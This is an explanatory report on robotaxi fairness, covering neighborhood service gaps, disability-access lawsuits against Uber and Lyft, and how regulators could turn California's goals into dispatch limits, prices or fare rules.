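Even a careful count of who lives inside a service zone doesn't show where the cars are. Suppose a city has a million people and the zone covers 300,000 of them. If a quarter of the people inside the zone are poor, compared with a fifth of those outside, the service appears to favor poorer residents. This might well happen with a zone drawn around an old city center. Adding the wealthy suburbs to the comparison would make it appear to favor them even more, without any change in the service.

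In the Phoenix area, more than 700 driverless cars cover about 315 square miles, according to Planning Magazine's *As Robotaxis Arrive, Cities Face a New Transportation Challenge*. Suppose two-thirds of the idle cars wait in the busiest third of that area. The rest would have a quarter as many idle cars per square mile, and pickups there would take twice as long, but the service map would not show the difference.

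*Fairness-aware Strategic Design of Station-based Electric Car-Sharing Systems* (2026) reviews earlier studies of other shared vehicles. In these studies, companies put vehicles in disadvantaged neighborhoods, but large gaps in actual service remained because of cost, lack of digital access, or dispatching that favored other places. A service-area map can therefore show which neighborhoods a fleet excludes, but not whether people in the rest are actually served.

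In the absence of field measurements, the closest evidence comes from simulations. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) simulated autonomous fleets in three cities, using three methods of coordinating the cars, and measured how much longer each trip took than it would on clear roads. Even after the study adjusted for trip length, which affects delay, clusters of neighboring zones got consistently worse service than the rest under every method. The gaps grew as the fleets got busier, and they were larger when the researchers grouped trips by where they started than by where they ended. Fleet-wide averages hid these gaps. The study measured trip delays, so it doesn't settle how long people would wait for a car, but it suggests that a driverless fleet can consistently serve some neighborhoods worse than others even if no one intends to discriminate.

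A fleet's objective can change which neighborhoods get better service. *Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services* (2025) simulated a Chicago transit system that included shared autonomous cars, and compared an ordinary objective with one that gave weight to equity. It scored each by how many jobs people could reach in 45 or 60 minutes. Under the equity objective, the gains shifted toward zones south and west of the center, and the north and northwest suburbs improved less. That tradeoff is probably why an operator wouldn't choose the equity objective on its own.

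### Guide dogs and wheelchairs

Refusals by drivers remain a problem for people with disabilities. On September 11, 2025, the US government sued Uber under the Americans with Disabilities Act, seeking $125 million for riders who had complained. The Justice Department alleges that Uber and its drivers routinely refuse people with service dogs or folding wheelchairs, charge some of them cleaning or cancellation fees, and won't let people who need the front seat sit there. The case followed years of reports from members of the National Federation of the Blind, according to the federation's *United States Department of Justice Sues Uber for $125 Million*.

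Uber disputes the allegations and says it has a "clear zero-tolerance policy for confirmed service denials", CBT News reported. In court, it argued that the relevant part of the law doesn't cover it because it is a technology company. On March 5, 2026, the judge declined to dismiss the case, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc* case page. The judge said that other courts had "soundly rejected" Uber's argument, and that the government had alleged that Uber had enough control over its drivers that it could be held responsible for their actions.

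This was an early ruling, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The suit was still pending in November, when the Justice Department (2026) filed a similar one against Lyft, seeking $53 million. Lyft drivers allegedly refused twice to take one of the riders in that complaint, former federal appeals judge David Tatel, because of his guide dog, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Lyft Drivers 'Insult And Demean' Disabled Riders*.

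An earlier case gives reason to doubt that better rules for drivers will be enough. In 2016, Uber settled with the National Federation of the Blind and agreed to remind drivers of their duty and dismiss those who knowingly refused a service animal. When monitoring ended in 2020, the federation asked for more time because drivers were still turning its members away. The court refused, finding that Uber had substantially complied and had reduced the incidents, "albeit only slightly", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026).

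The federation's California affiliate, LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, and the Foundation Fighting Blindness all wrote to the CPUC in support of Waymo's expansion. Many of the 29 supporters mentioned Waymo's work in the community, and some may have ties to the company, but blind riders have their own reasons to want robotaxis. Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind, who has a guide dog, told Planning Magazine, "I am denied rides left and right." In 2025, at almost 37, Stanley took a robotaxi and was alone in a vehicle for the first time.

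Blind passengers have to find a robotaxi with nobody inside to call out to them, so Waymo now lets riders sound the horn. Juurikas describes a Tesla robotaxi that left a couple a quarter of a mile from their restaurant in 91-degree heat. A Tesla employee in the car couldn't get the drop-off corrected. Some passengers couldn't have made that walk.

Wheelchair users benefit less. Someone whose chair folds can use an ordinary car but may need help stowing the chair. Since a 2020 settlement, Lyft has required drivers to help unless they physically can't, but a robotaxi has no driver to help. Someone who travels seated in a powered chair needs a vehicle with a ramp or lift, and the Jaguars that have made up most of Waymo's fleet are ordinary passenger cars. The CPUC requires operators' safety procedures to work for people with limited mobility, but that rule doesn't require any number of accessible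 cars.

Having only a few accessible cars would also mean long waits. If one idle car in 25 has a ramp, the nearest one is about five times as far away as the nearest car of any kind, so a three-minute pickup becomes 15 minutes. Cutting that to six minutes would require ramps on a quarter of the idle cars. An operator could also shorten the wait by reserving accessible cars for the people who need them, but that leaves expensive vehicles idle.

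According to the Congressional Research Service, the ADA doesn't require companies to buy accessible automobiles. Uber and Lyft have mostly offered them only where local rules, partnerships or payments such as California's accessible-ride fund gave them a reason to. Three lawsuits over the shortage have gone to trial, and the companies won all three. The courts found that the riders hadn't shown a reasonable change that would produce useful service. One court attributed the shortage to how few drivers with suitable vehicles wanted to work for the apps. A robotaxi operator couldn't use that defense, because it chooses its own cars. It could still argue that the cost is unreasonable, and a court might agree.

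The National Association of City Transportation Officials, in *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), judges that robotaxis have fallen far short of what was promised, including to people with disabilities. San Diego's transit agency also warned that stalled robotaxis could delay paratransit, the door-to-door service that many wheelchair users now depend on. It cited the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, when Waymo cars stopped and blocked intersections.

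### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would choose the neighborhoods from public data before anyone had seen how the fleet performed. Testers would request rides of similar length from matched pairs of places at the same moment. They would need to test trips both into and out of each neighborhood, because a low location value mostly hurts people heading there, while a lack of idle cars hurts people leaving.

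For each request they would note the fare before and after discounts, the promised wait, the actual wait, and whether a car came at all. The last of these is easy to lose. Here is an invented result:

| | Downtown | Outlying district |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 |
| Riders picked up | 98 | 80 |
| Average wait of riders picked up | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Requests picked up within 10 minutes | 95 | 68 |

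Nearly a third of requests in the outlying district got no car within ten minutes, compared with one in twenty downtown. The average waits differ by a minute, and an operator could truthfully publish them as proof of even service, but they leave out people who never got a ride. The share of all requests picked up within a set time counts those people, and it can also count people outside the service zone by treating their requests as always failing.

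If individual waits typically vary by about four minutes around the average, roughly 250 rides in each of two neighborhoods would be enough to detect a one-minute difference in average wait most of the time. At $20 a ride, this test would cost around $10,000. Comparing every neighborhood in a city would cost far more, and only the operator already has the data.

Once the data is available, an operator will say that the outlying district gets fewer requests and that a fair comparison has to allow for this. That's right up to a point. It's unreasonable to expect the same pickup time among scattered farmhouses as in a dense downtown, and a raw gap between them isn't evidence of mistreatment.

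Adjusting for demand can hide poor service, because the number of requests depends on the service. Suppose two districts each have 200 people an hour who would ride if a car came in three minutes. In the first, cars do come in three minutes, and all 200 people request one. In the second, pickups take 12 minutes, so half the people travel another way and the operator records 100 requests. An analyst who adjusts for demand will compare the second district with others that produce 100 requests an hour. If pickups take 12 minutes there too, the analyst will find no gap, even though slow pickups halved the second district's requests.

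The claim that service areas follow demand is circular in the same way, since people outside the zone send no requests. Counting how often people open the app and leave would help a little, but it would miss those who stopped opening the app after learning that no car will come.

Population, jobs, time of day and road speeds are safer to adjust for, because a robotaxi operator has little influence over them. Trips on Uber and Lyft could be another guide, as Brown's records and Chicago's show, though they also reflect how those companies treated each neighborhood. Distance from the depot is less safe, because the operator chose where to put the depot. Income is the worst choice when the question is whether poorer neighborhoods get worse service, because adjusting for it removes the difference the test is meant to find. Publishing the raw gap alongside each adjusted one would let readers see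 which adjustment made it shrink.

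## How can a public goal be written so that software can follow it?

A fair test can show that people in one district wait longer than people in another, but it can't determine how much longer is too long. Someone has to choose that limit before engineers can build it into dispatch software. Regulators have mostly avoided choosing one.

In November 2020 the CPUC (2020) adopted four goals for robotaxi service: protect passenger safety; expand the benefits of the technology to all Californians; improve transportation options for everyone, particularly in disadvantaged and low-income communities; and reduce greenhouse gases and air pollution, particularly in disadvantaged communities. The final text of the second goal adds "including people with disabilities", as quoted in *Reply to Protest and Comments to Application for Driverless Deployment Permit* (2021), a filing by Cruise, then a competitor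 of Waymo.

### Four goals without numbers

An operator could hardly fail any of these goals, because none has a measure, a level or a date.

Passenger safety could mean preventing crashes, assaults by strangers in a shared car, or drop-offs in dangerous places. The goal sets no acceptable rate for any of them. CPUC staff check an operator's passenger safety plan, but a plan isn't evidence that passengers are safe.

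An operator with a single wheelchair-accessible van could claim to have met the second goal. In the draft decision, the CPUC "elects not to define 'accessibility' at this time", which two disability-rights groups, DREDF and Disability Rights California, criticized in their *Comments on Proposed Decision of California PUC Commissioner Shiroma*. San Francisco's transportation agencies, SFMTA and SFCTA, wanted a goal of equivalent service for people with disabilities, including wheelchair users (*Opening Comments*, 2020). The CPUC added people with disabilities to the second goal but still set no specific accessibility targets, as Streetsblog SF's *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision* (2020) pointed out.

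The third goal has no baseline for measuring improvement. If robotaxis arrive in a neighborhood and the transit agency then cuts a bus route, some residents gain an option and others lose one. The San Francisco agencies also found it hard to tell this goal from the second.

The fourth goal comes closest to being checkable, since emissions have a unit. But a robotaxi ride that replaces a trip in a gasoline car lowers emissions, while one that replaces a walk raises them, and the goal doesn't specify which comparison to make. The CPUC's separate Clean Miles Standard is more specific, requiring ride-hailing and robotaxi companies to file plans to reach 90% zero-emission miles and no greenhouse gas emissions by 2030. An all-electric fleet would meet the mileage target immediately, no matter how many miles it drove without passengers.

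The CPUC's draft *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) calls the goals "guiding principles" and deliberately puts off numerical targets until the industry matures. Companies had argued that it was impossible to set sensible targets for a service that barely existed, that some targets might require technology that didn't exist yet, and that strict ones could keep the service from ever becoming financially viable. They also objected that other carriers faced no such goals. The San Francisco agencies agreed that it was too early for uniform performance standards, but wanted operators to show some progress toward the goals before the CPUC gave them a deployment permit.

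The companies' first argument is much weaker now that Waymo gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week in California. The CPUC opened a new robotaxi rulemaking in August 2025. A draft of the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), issued this September, covers exemptions, permits, airports, vehicles without driver controls, and notice of changes in where the cars can drive. It doesn't propose targets for the four goals.

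### Weights, limits and prices

An operator's software can include a public goal as a weight, a limit or a price. Let *x* be a plan for where each car in the fleet waits and which riders it takes. Let *F* be whatever the operator wants to maximize, and let *W* be something the public wants less of, such as the average wait in the worst-served zone.

$$\text{Weight:}\quad \max_x\ F(x) - k\,W(x)$$

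$$\text{Limit:}\quad \max_x\ F(x)\quad \text{subject to}\quad W(x)\le 6$$

$$\text{Price:}\quad \max_x\ F(x) - p\,W(x)$$

With a weight, the software trades the public goal against the operator's own at a fixed rate, *k*, as it did with the bonus for trips to a neglected district in the earlier dispatch example. With a limit, the software can choose any option that keeps the wait at or below six minutes. A service floor, the minimum service an operator must provide in every zone, is also a limit. With a price, the operator pays the city *p* for each unit of *W* or each empty mile.

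The formulas for a weight and a price look alike, but *k* is only a number in the operator's code, while *p* is money the operator pays. The operator has no reason of its own to keep a weight at the agreed value, but it will respond to a price to protect its profit, provided the city measures the waits or the miles correctly.

### Twelve cars and two zones

Suppose 12 idle cars cover two zones of equal size. Riders make 90 requests an hour in the busy zone and 10 in the quiet one. The average wait in a zone is 12 minutes divided by the square root of the number of idle cars there.

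| Cars in busy zone | Cars in quiet zone | Wait in busy zone | Wait in quiet zone | Average rider's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3.8 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 4.26 minutes |
| 9 | 3 | 4.0 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 4.29 minutes |
| 8 | 4 | 4.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 4.42 minutes |
| 6 | 6 | 4.9 minutes | 4.9 minutes | 4.90 minutes |

Software that minimizes the average wait places ten cars in the busy zone and two in the quiet one. If the wait in each zone is limited to six minutes, the software moves two cars from the busy zone to the quiet one. Waits then fall by two and a half minutes in the quiet zone and rise by 27 seconds in the busy one, and the average wait rises by about nine seconds. Making waits equal in both zones would instead raise the average by 38 seconds.

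A weight can produce the same placement as the ceiling. If the software counts each minute of waiting in the quiet zone as three minutes, it will place eight cars in the busy zone and four in the quiet one. Any weight between about 2.4 and 4.2 gives the same result.

A price can do the same. Suppose the operator loses 30 cents in future business for every minute a rider waits (an invented figure). If the city charged it 65 cents for each minute that a rider in the quiet zone waits, it would choose eight and four. It would then owe the city $39 an hour, whereas the six-minute ceiling would cost it less than $5 an hour in lost business. If the city charged only for average waits above six minutes, the operator would choose the same placement and owe nothing.

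### What the limit costs

The shadow price of a limit is the rate at which the operator's objective worsens as the limit is tightened. Here the objective is total waiting time, so the shadow price is how much total waiting time rises for each unit the ceiling is lowered.

If the operator could divide cars into fractions and the city lowered the six-minute ceiling by one second, the ten riders an hour in the quiet zone would wait ten seconds less in total. The 90 riders in the busy zone would wait about 32 seconds more in total, because part of a car would have moved away. Total waiting would therefore rise by about 22 seconds an hour, which is the shadow price of lowering the ceiling by one second.

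The weight and the charge follow from these figures. The busy zone loses 32 seconds for every ten the quiet zone gains, so the software will make the trade if it counts each quiet-zone second 3.2 times. It already counts each one once, so the extra weight is 2.2. Multiplying that by 30 cents a minute gives the 65-cent charge. A regulator who knows the shadow price can convert any of the three forms into the others.

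A shadow price also shows whether a limit changes how the fleet runs. A nine-minute ceiling would have a shadow price of zero, because riders in the quiet zone would wait only 8.5 minutes without it. A four-minute ceiling in both zones would need nine idle cars in each, six more than the operator has. The operator would have to buy cars, raise fares to reduce demand, or stop serving the quiet zone.

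The three forms give different results when conditions change. Suppose requests in the busy zone double to 180 an hour while the number of idle cars stays at 12. With a weight of three, the software moves a car back to the busy zone, and the wait in the quiet zone rises to 6.9 minutes. The ceiling would keep that wait at six minutes, but the extra waiting it causes across the whole fleet would rise from about 15 minutes an hour to about 56. A city should therefore use a ceiling if it cares most about guaranteeing service, and a weight or a price if it worries more about an unexpectedly large amount of extra waiting.

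A price suits harms that grow with each mile driven, such as traffic. Suppose it costs 90 cents in electricity and wear to send an empty car three miles to a quiet zone, and the move raises the car's expected earnings by $1.50. The operator sends the car. If the city charges 25 cents for each empty mile, the move costs $1.65 and the car stays where it is. The charge reduces traffic but lengthens waits in the quiet zone, so the city may also need to require a minimum level of service there. The CPUC's third and fourth goals can conflict in the same way, and the CPUC didn't rank them.

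### What fairness costs in simulated fleets

*Reproducibility in the Control of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2025), a review, finds that research on controlling robotaxi fleets has concentrated on time and money and that equity is underexplored. The studies that include equity mostly find that doing so delays riders only slightly, but they are simulations and define fairness differently.

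Ganassoli, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *Justice-informed Planning of Intermodal Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems under Operational Constraints*, modeled commuting within Manhattan by robotaxi, subway, bicycle and foot. One version minimized average travel time. The other penalized commutes longer than 20 minutes by the square of the excess, so a 30-minute commute counted four times as heavily as a 25-minute one. Compared with the first version, the second cut that penalty by about a fifth, from 8.51 to 6.69, and lengthened the average commute by 22 seconds, from 14.26 minutes to 14.63.

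Cutting fares made a much bigger difference. The model gives each neighborhood a travel budget, and many people on the edges of the island couldn't afford the faster options. The penalty fell to 0.66 when the researchers made the subway free, and to 0.34 when they made everything free. Better placement of cars does little for people who can't pay the fare. The model also assigns every commuter a route, which a robotaxi company can't do, so the 22-second figure may be too optimistic.

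*HCRide* (Jiang, Yang and Wang, 2025) combines a weight and a limit in one dispatch system, tested on ride records from Shenzhen and New York. The weight penalizes waits that differ from a benchmark for the area and hour. For the limit, the researchers allowed at most 15% of trips to send drivers to places they prefer to avoid. During training, the software adjusts a penalty on these unwanted trips, raising it when their share exceeds the limit and lowering it when it doesn't.

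The system cut the average wait in Shenzhen by 5.5% and the unevenness of waits between areas by 13.4%, compared with software that minimizes current waits without looking ahead. Unwanted trips fell from 18.2% of the total to about 14.7%, just under the cap. These results don't prove that fairness can be added without lengthening waits, because the system also looks ahead, which shortens waits by itself. A planner would want to compare it with the same software without the fairness weight.

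The benchmark is also debatable because it allows longer waits where there are more passengers for each driver who likes to work there. If two areas have 20 passengers each, and ten drivers favor the first while five favor the second, a wait twice as long in the second counts as fair. A neighborhood that drivers avoid would therefore score well on fairness despite slow service.

A weight's effect also depends on the rest of the software. *RideSkill* (2026) varied a fairness weight from 0 to 1 in a system that also repositions empty cars. The weight had less effect when repositioning was on, because sending idle cars to busy areas had already evened out their earnings. Fairness between vehicles matters to human drivers but hardly to robotaxis, and moving cars to busy areas could leave riders in quiet areas worse off. A rule that covers dispatch but not repositioning could therefore miss much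 of what determines who waits.

### When a service floor helps richer riders

Even a floor that works as intended can favor people with more money. In *Regulating For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles for An Equitable Multimodal Transportation Network*, Gao and Li (2023) modeled San Francisco with one robotaxi company that maximizes profit, a transit agency that maximizes ridership within its budget, and travelers at three income levels. Without regulation, the company kept its idle cars mostly in the center. As robotaxis became cheaper to run, travel improved overall, but the gaps between neighborhoods and between income groups widened.

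Gao and Li then imposed a ceiling on the average wait in every zone. A loose ceiling changed nothing. As they tightened it, the company moved cars into outlying zones, earned less and raised its fares. The gap between neighborhoods narrowed, but the gap between income groups grew, because the people in outlying zones who could afford to ride benefited most. Overall inequality fell at first and then rose.

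Some of this result comes from the model's assumptions. Its settings imply that a high-income traveler would pay 16 times as much as a low-income one to avoid a minute of waiting, so a policy that shortens waits and raises fares is bound to favor high-income travelers. Gao and Li tuned the settings so that fares and transit use roughly matched San Francisco's, but other settings might have matched too. The direction of the result is plausible and agrees with what Ganassoli and colleagues found about budgets.

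In the model, a tax on each robotaxi ride worked better when it paid for cheaper transit for low-income travelers in the outlying zones. Both gaps narrowed at first. A small tax could fund a generous discount because only some travelers received it, and the company kept most of its outlying cars because some of those travelers took a robotaxi to the station. Transit ridership rose until the subsidy reached $5.60 a trip. Above that, the tax worsened robotaxi service enough that fewer people used it to reach transit, and both gaps eventually widened again.

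Gao and Li point to real charges of this kind. In 2019, New York began charging $2.75 for a solo ride and 75 cents for a shared one in parts of Manhattan, to help fund the subway. San Francisco began taxing fares in 2020, at 3.25% for solo rides and 1.5% for shared ones. Neither charge depends on empty miles, so an operator pays nothing extra when a car circles between rides.

### How to meet a target without improving service

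Once a number affects an operator's costs, the operator's engineers have a reason to improve that number by the cheapest means available. New York's utilization rule led to lockouts, and a rule on waiting times could go wrong in similar ways.

Suppose the quiet zone's ten riders would wait 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 minutes, an average of 8.5. The rule caps the average wait at six minutes but counts only requests that the operator accepts. The operator could refuse the four longest pickups, which would lower the average to 5.5 minutes. It would then meet the cap without sending any more cars to the zone, and four more people would have no ride.

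The measure suggested earlier for a fair test, the share of all requests picked up within a set time, prevents this. If that time is ten minutes, seven of the ten riders would get a car in time if none were refused, but only six if some were, so refusing riders lowers the score. New York uses this type of rule for wheelchair-accessible vehicles, requiring that 90% of requests get one within 15 minutes, according to Gao and Li.

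That still leaves loopholes. An operator could:

- quote a 20-minute wait, so that people close the app before making a request;
- ask riders to walk three blocks, which shortens the drive to the pickup;
- serve the easy half of a large zone well enough to carry the other half;
- make up for a poor rush hour with quick pickups at three in the morning;
- raise fares in the quiet zone until hardly anyone there asks for a ride;
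- remove the zone from its service area.

A regulator could close most of these loopholes by starting the clock when a rider first asks for a quote, counting the walk, using small zones, scoring each part of the day separately and setting the map in advance. Closing the fifth would take a rule on fares. Every added definition makes the rule longer and harder for the public to follow, so a city might do best to start with a few measures and tighten them as operators find ways around them.

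The CPUC's four goals could take the following form. The second row is New York's wheelchair rule, and the 90% in the fourth row comes from California's Clean Miles Standard. The other numbers are invented.

| Goal | Form | A version that people could check |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger safety | Limit | No more than two injuries or assaults inside the cars per million rides in any year |
| Benefits for all, including people with disabilities | Limit | 90% of requests for a wheelchair-accessible car get one within 15 minutes |
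| Better options for disadvantaged communities | Limit and price | 90% of requests in every zone get a car within ten minutes, and a charge on rides funds cheaper transit for low-income residents |
| Lower emissions | Limit and price | 90% of miles are in zero-emission vehicles, and each empty mile costs 25 cents |

Safety fits a limit best. With a weight, a high enough fare could outweigh a risk to the passenger.

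### The same fare for the same ride

A fare rule can also limit what information the software may use. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Smith and Wansley propose that fares be transparent and rider-neutral. "Transparent" means that the operator submits the fare for every ride to a public regulator. The CPUC already collects data on each ride in California, so this would add one more figure. "Rider-neutral" means that the operator can't set the fare using a rider's past choices or anything that stands in for willingness to pay. Two people who request the same trip under the same demand conditions pay the same fare. The fare can still rise with demand, distance, and the empty miles the ride is expected to cause.

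The law professors Smith and Wansley compare the danger to the one facing a farmer who can reach the market only by one company's railroad. Once the crop is ripe, the railroad can charge nearly the crop's full value, and a farmer who foresees this won't plant. Similarly, robotaxi software could detect that someone rarely turns down a high fare, infer that the person has no car, and charge more. People who expect this will keep their cars.

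Smith and Wansley answer three objections, one of which is that public fares would help rival operators keep prices high without an explicit agreement. They accept this but doubt it would matter much, since pricing algorithms could coordinate anyway. That reply is fairly weak, because published fares could still make coordination easier. A regulator could keep recent fares confidential, but newcomers would then lose the price information that Smith and Wansley hope will attract them.

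Another objection is that operators could target small groups instead of individuals. A rider's fare might go up because the neighbors had given up their cars. Smith and Wansley concede that this is a difficult tradeoff and suggest letting demand-based fares vary only between whole neighborhoods or census tracts. That would stop an operator from singling out one apartment block, but the operator could still charge more in a poor district with few buses than in a richer one.

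The last objection is that a monopolist could raise everyone's fares. High fares should attract competitors, but Smith and Wansley admit that the cost of entering the market may keep them away. They propose that legislators give regulators the power to set fares, and they hope the threat of its use will be enough. Transparent fares would at least make an increase visible to everyone.

They expect regulators to check compliance easily by comparing fares for similar trips at similar times, but this may be harder than it sounds. In the Consumer Reports test, people saw different fares for the same ride, and the companies attributed the differences to prices that change every second. An operator could give a regulator the same explanation unless it also had to record the demand conditions behind each fare. The rule would also have to cover discounts, since Uber and Lyft admit to personalizing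 them. It should cover waits as well, because software barred from charging more to riders who don't own a car could still make them wait longer.

### Who picks the numbers

If no one else chooses the weights, the operator's engineers do. A regulator could leave the software to the engineers and set only the results it must achieve, such as the six minutes. People disagree about which public body should set those results. In its 2020 draft, the CPUC refused to let cities set their own terms, because local rules could conflict and would give each city a veto. But cities know their own streets and bus routes. A state could define the measures and let each city choose its numbers within a range, though the CPUC would probably consider that a patchwork too.

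The San Francisco agencies proposed instead that each operator publish plans for disability access, equity and air quality in its own service area, which the public could criticize before the CPUC granted a permit. This would have given residents something specific to respond to without setting one number for the whole state. The CPUC's draft required only the passenger safety plan and reports on whether operators had consulted advocates for disabled and low-income people.

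California has shown that the public can take part in setting numerical targets. According to the CPUC, the state's air regulator set the Clean Miles targets after six public workshops and rounds of written and spoken comments. The process began in February 2019, and the targets took effect in October 2022. However, most of the parties to the CPUC's 2020 decision were companies, trade groups, public agencies and established advocacy groups, and a hospital cleaner who gets home after midnight is unlikely to file comments.

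A city could make this easier by asking people about outcomes, since few residents could choose between a weight of two and a weight of four. Many could use the two-zone table to decide whether 27 more seconds downtown is a fair exchange for two and a half minutes saved in the outlying zone. If a panel of residents preferred eight cars and four to every other placement, engineers could calculate that the weight must lie between 2.4 and 4.2. The panel would need to include people from both zones, people outside the service area, and bus riders and cyclists who share the road with the empty cars.

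Such a panel would also need to know the rules in force. Operators may object that people who know the rules will exploit them. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) tested this objection for a European Union law that requires platforms to tell workers the main factors in automated decisions. Wang and Fielbaum simulated 500 Manhattan drivers, each guided by an AI model trying to maximize the driver's income, and showed the models the platform's rule for repositioning empty cars.

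When simulated drivers could see the rule, they turned down about 25% of the platform's offers to move, compared with about 80% before. Disclosure reduced the platform's profit by 3.7% when the rule sent cars to places where the platform had just lost requests, but did not reduce it when the rule relied on a demand forecast. Real drivers might respond differently. A robotaxi fleet has no drivers to exploit the rule, and the European law gives riders no similar right to see it.

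## Can outsiders infer the objective from what the fleet does?

Operators seldom publish their dispatch and pricing rules, so researchers have tried to infer them from how cars and prices move. They have learned a fair amount about what the rules do, but it is much harder to learn what the rules are meant to achieve, partly because of a mathematical problem that more data doesn't solve.

### Forty-three apps and no rides

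In the spring of 2015, Chen, Mislove and Wilson ran 43 simulated copies of Uber's rider app for two weeks in midtown Manhattan and two in downtown San Francisco (*Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, 2015). The real app sent its location to Uber every five seconds, and Uber's server replied with the eight nearest cars of each type, the estimated wait, and the surge multiplier applied to the normal fare. The researchers' script sent the same messages from 43 accounts, with reported locations close enough together to show most of the cars in the area, and never requested a ride.

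To check their method, the researchers replayed New York's 2013 taxi records in a simulator that, like Uber's app, showed only the eight nearest cars. They detected 97% of the taxis and 95% of the disappearances that usually mean a pickup. They also ran all 43 apps in quiet neighborhoods at four in the morning and saw no surge, so their monitoring probably didn't raise prices. Lyft later suggested that Consumer Reports' volunteers had raised prices in this way, but the earlier test covered only Uber.

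The study found that Uber divided each city into areas, each with its own surge multiplier, and recalculated the multipliers every five minutes. A multiplier rose when waits grew longer and when pickups began to use up the free cars. Two people a few meters apart, on either side of a boundary, could see very different fares. Around Times Square, riders could have found a lower multiplier 10% to 20% of the time by walking to the next area. In more than half of those cases, it was lower by at least 0.5. A drop from 2.0 to 1.5 saves a quarter of the fare.

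Even so, the researchers couldn't forecast the next price well. Their models explained between 37% and 57% of the variation, and the researchers suspected that Uber was using data they couldn't see.

The study's clearest effect on Uber was that the company began fixing a pricing bug. In April 2015, individual apps began to show a different price from neighboring apps for 20 to 30 seconds at a time. The researchers reported this in August, and Uber's engineers traced it to a bug that sent random customers the price from the previous five minutes.

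Chen and colleagues suggested only that Uber seemed to want some slack in its supply of cars. But an operator would raise fares as free cars ran out whether it wanted more revenue, more completed trips or shorter waits, because a wild goose chase makes all three worse, as it did in the rainy zone described earlier.

Other researchers can't easily recheck the results. Chen and colleagues explain on the project's page that Uber's terms of service kept them from publishing their data, though they offered to share part of it with researchers at well-known institutions.

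### What drivers' records add

A rider's app doesn't show what the driver earns. The Oxford researchers got that information through data protection law, but most American drivers have no comparable right to their data. For *FairFare* (2025), Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built a web tool with a Colorado drivers' union to measure how much of each fare Uber kept. The union had lost a fight over a transparency bill in 2023, and some of its organizers thought lawmakers had trusted the companies' lobbyists because the lobbyists could cite internal data.

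The researchers first proposed that drivers put a code in their cars that passengers could scan to enter what they had paid. Drivers turned this down because one passenger complaint could get them removed from the app. Instead, they logged in through Argyle, a company that retrieves gig workers' pay records. Argyle's records from Uber included the passenger's price, but its records from Lyft didn't, so FairFare covered only Uber.

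The study used 76,625 trips by 45 drivers, going back to January 2017. Uber kept about 30% of the fare on average, peaking at around 44% in 2021 and 2022 and reaching a low of about 24% in 2024. Drivers had guessed that Uber kept 55%, and thought 21% would be fair.

| | All trips | Surge trips |
|---|---|---|
| Average price to the rider | $24.71 | $30.64 |
| Average fee kept by Uber | $7.44 | $10.38 |
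| Average base pay to the driver | $13.60 | $13.80 |

On surge trips, riders paid about $6 more and Uber's fee was about $3 higher, but the driver's base pay rose by only 20 cents. This suggests that surge fares may do little to bring out drivers. The evidence isn't conclusive. The table leaves out bonuses, which may have passed more of the surge to drivers, and it combines years in which Uber used different pay formulas.

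The 30% average is probably somewhat too high because the researchers dropped every trip on which Uber's fee was negative, which can happen when Uber discounts the ride and takes a loss. The drivers were also volunteers recruited by one union.

In June 2024, Colorado's governor signed a transparency law. Since February 2025, the apps have had to show, on one screen after each ride, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Organizers told the researchers that FairFare had helped them negotiate the bill, but Calacci and colleagues can't trace any particular clause to it. One of the researchers also works part-time for the union. The data was less useful for public campaigning because averages hid the extreme cases that organizers wanted to show.

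FairFare shows how Uber splits fares with drivers, but not why. When Uber's share fell from 44% to 24%, the company may have been paying more to attract drivers or charging less to attract riders, or the mix of trips may have changed.

### Two objectives that pick the same trips

Suppose every ride costs $2 a mile and carries one passenger. One operator's software maximizes revenue, and another's maximizes passenger-miles. Each operator has one free car and two ride requests.

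| Request | Distance | Fare at $2 a mile | Fare when B's area has a 2× surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 miles | $16 | $16 |
| B | 5 miles | $10 | $20 |

At the fixed fare, both operators take A. They still make the same choices when they plan ahead, because every location is worth exactly twice as much in dollars as in passenger-miles, so both rank their options in the same order. An outsider couldn't tell from any number of these trips which objective either company had chosen.

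The two fleets choose different trips when fares are no longer proportional to distance. With the surge, the revenue fleet takes B and the passenger-mile fleet still takes A. A minimum fare would also lead them to choose differently. With a $7 minimum, a one-mile trip and a three-mile trip would both cost $7. Other things being equal, the revenue fleet would prefer the shorter trip because it frees the car sooner, and the passenger-mile fleet would prefer the longer one.

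To use such a moment, an outsider has to know about both requests, but public trip records such as Chicago's leave out the ones the software passed over.

If the city capped surge fares, the revenue fleet would go back to taking A, while the passenger-mile fleet would carry on as before. A city that had guessed the wrong objective would therefore misjudge the cap's effect.

### Why so many goals fit

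Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a goal from behavior. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) described every reward function that would make a given behavior optimal, and showed that there are many. The simplest gives every action the same reward, so any behavior is optimal.

Other examples are less trivial. Ng and colleagues had shown in 1999 that a designer can pick any number Φ for each situation, add the following to the reward, and leave the best behavior unchanged:

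$$\gamma\,\Phi(\text{next situation}) - \Phi(\text{present situation})$$

This is potential shaping, and γ is the discount factor from the dispatch formula. Suppose that each trip or wait takes one turn, γ is 0.9, and Φ is $10 for an outlying district and zero everywhere else. The software then adds $9 to the reward for entering the district, subtracts $10 for leaving it, and subtracts $1 for each turn that a car stays there. A car that enters gains $9 and, if it leaves on the next turn, loses $10, which is worth $9 after the discount. The gains and losses also cancel if the car stays longer before leaving.

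An operator could truthfully announce a $9 bonus for every trip into a neglected neighborhood without changing its service, if it quietly took the money back when cars left. The software would then send every car exactly where it would have gone anyway.

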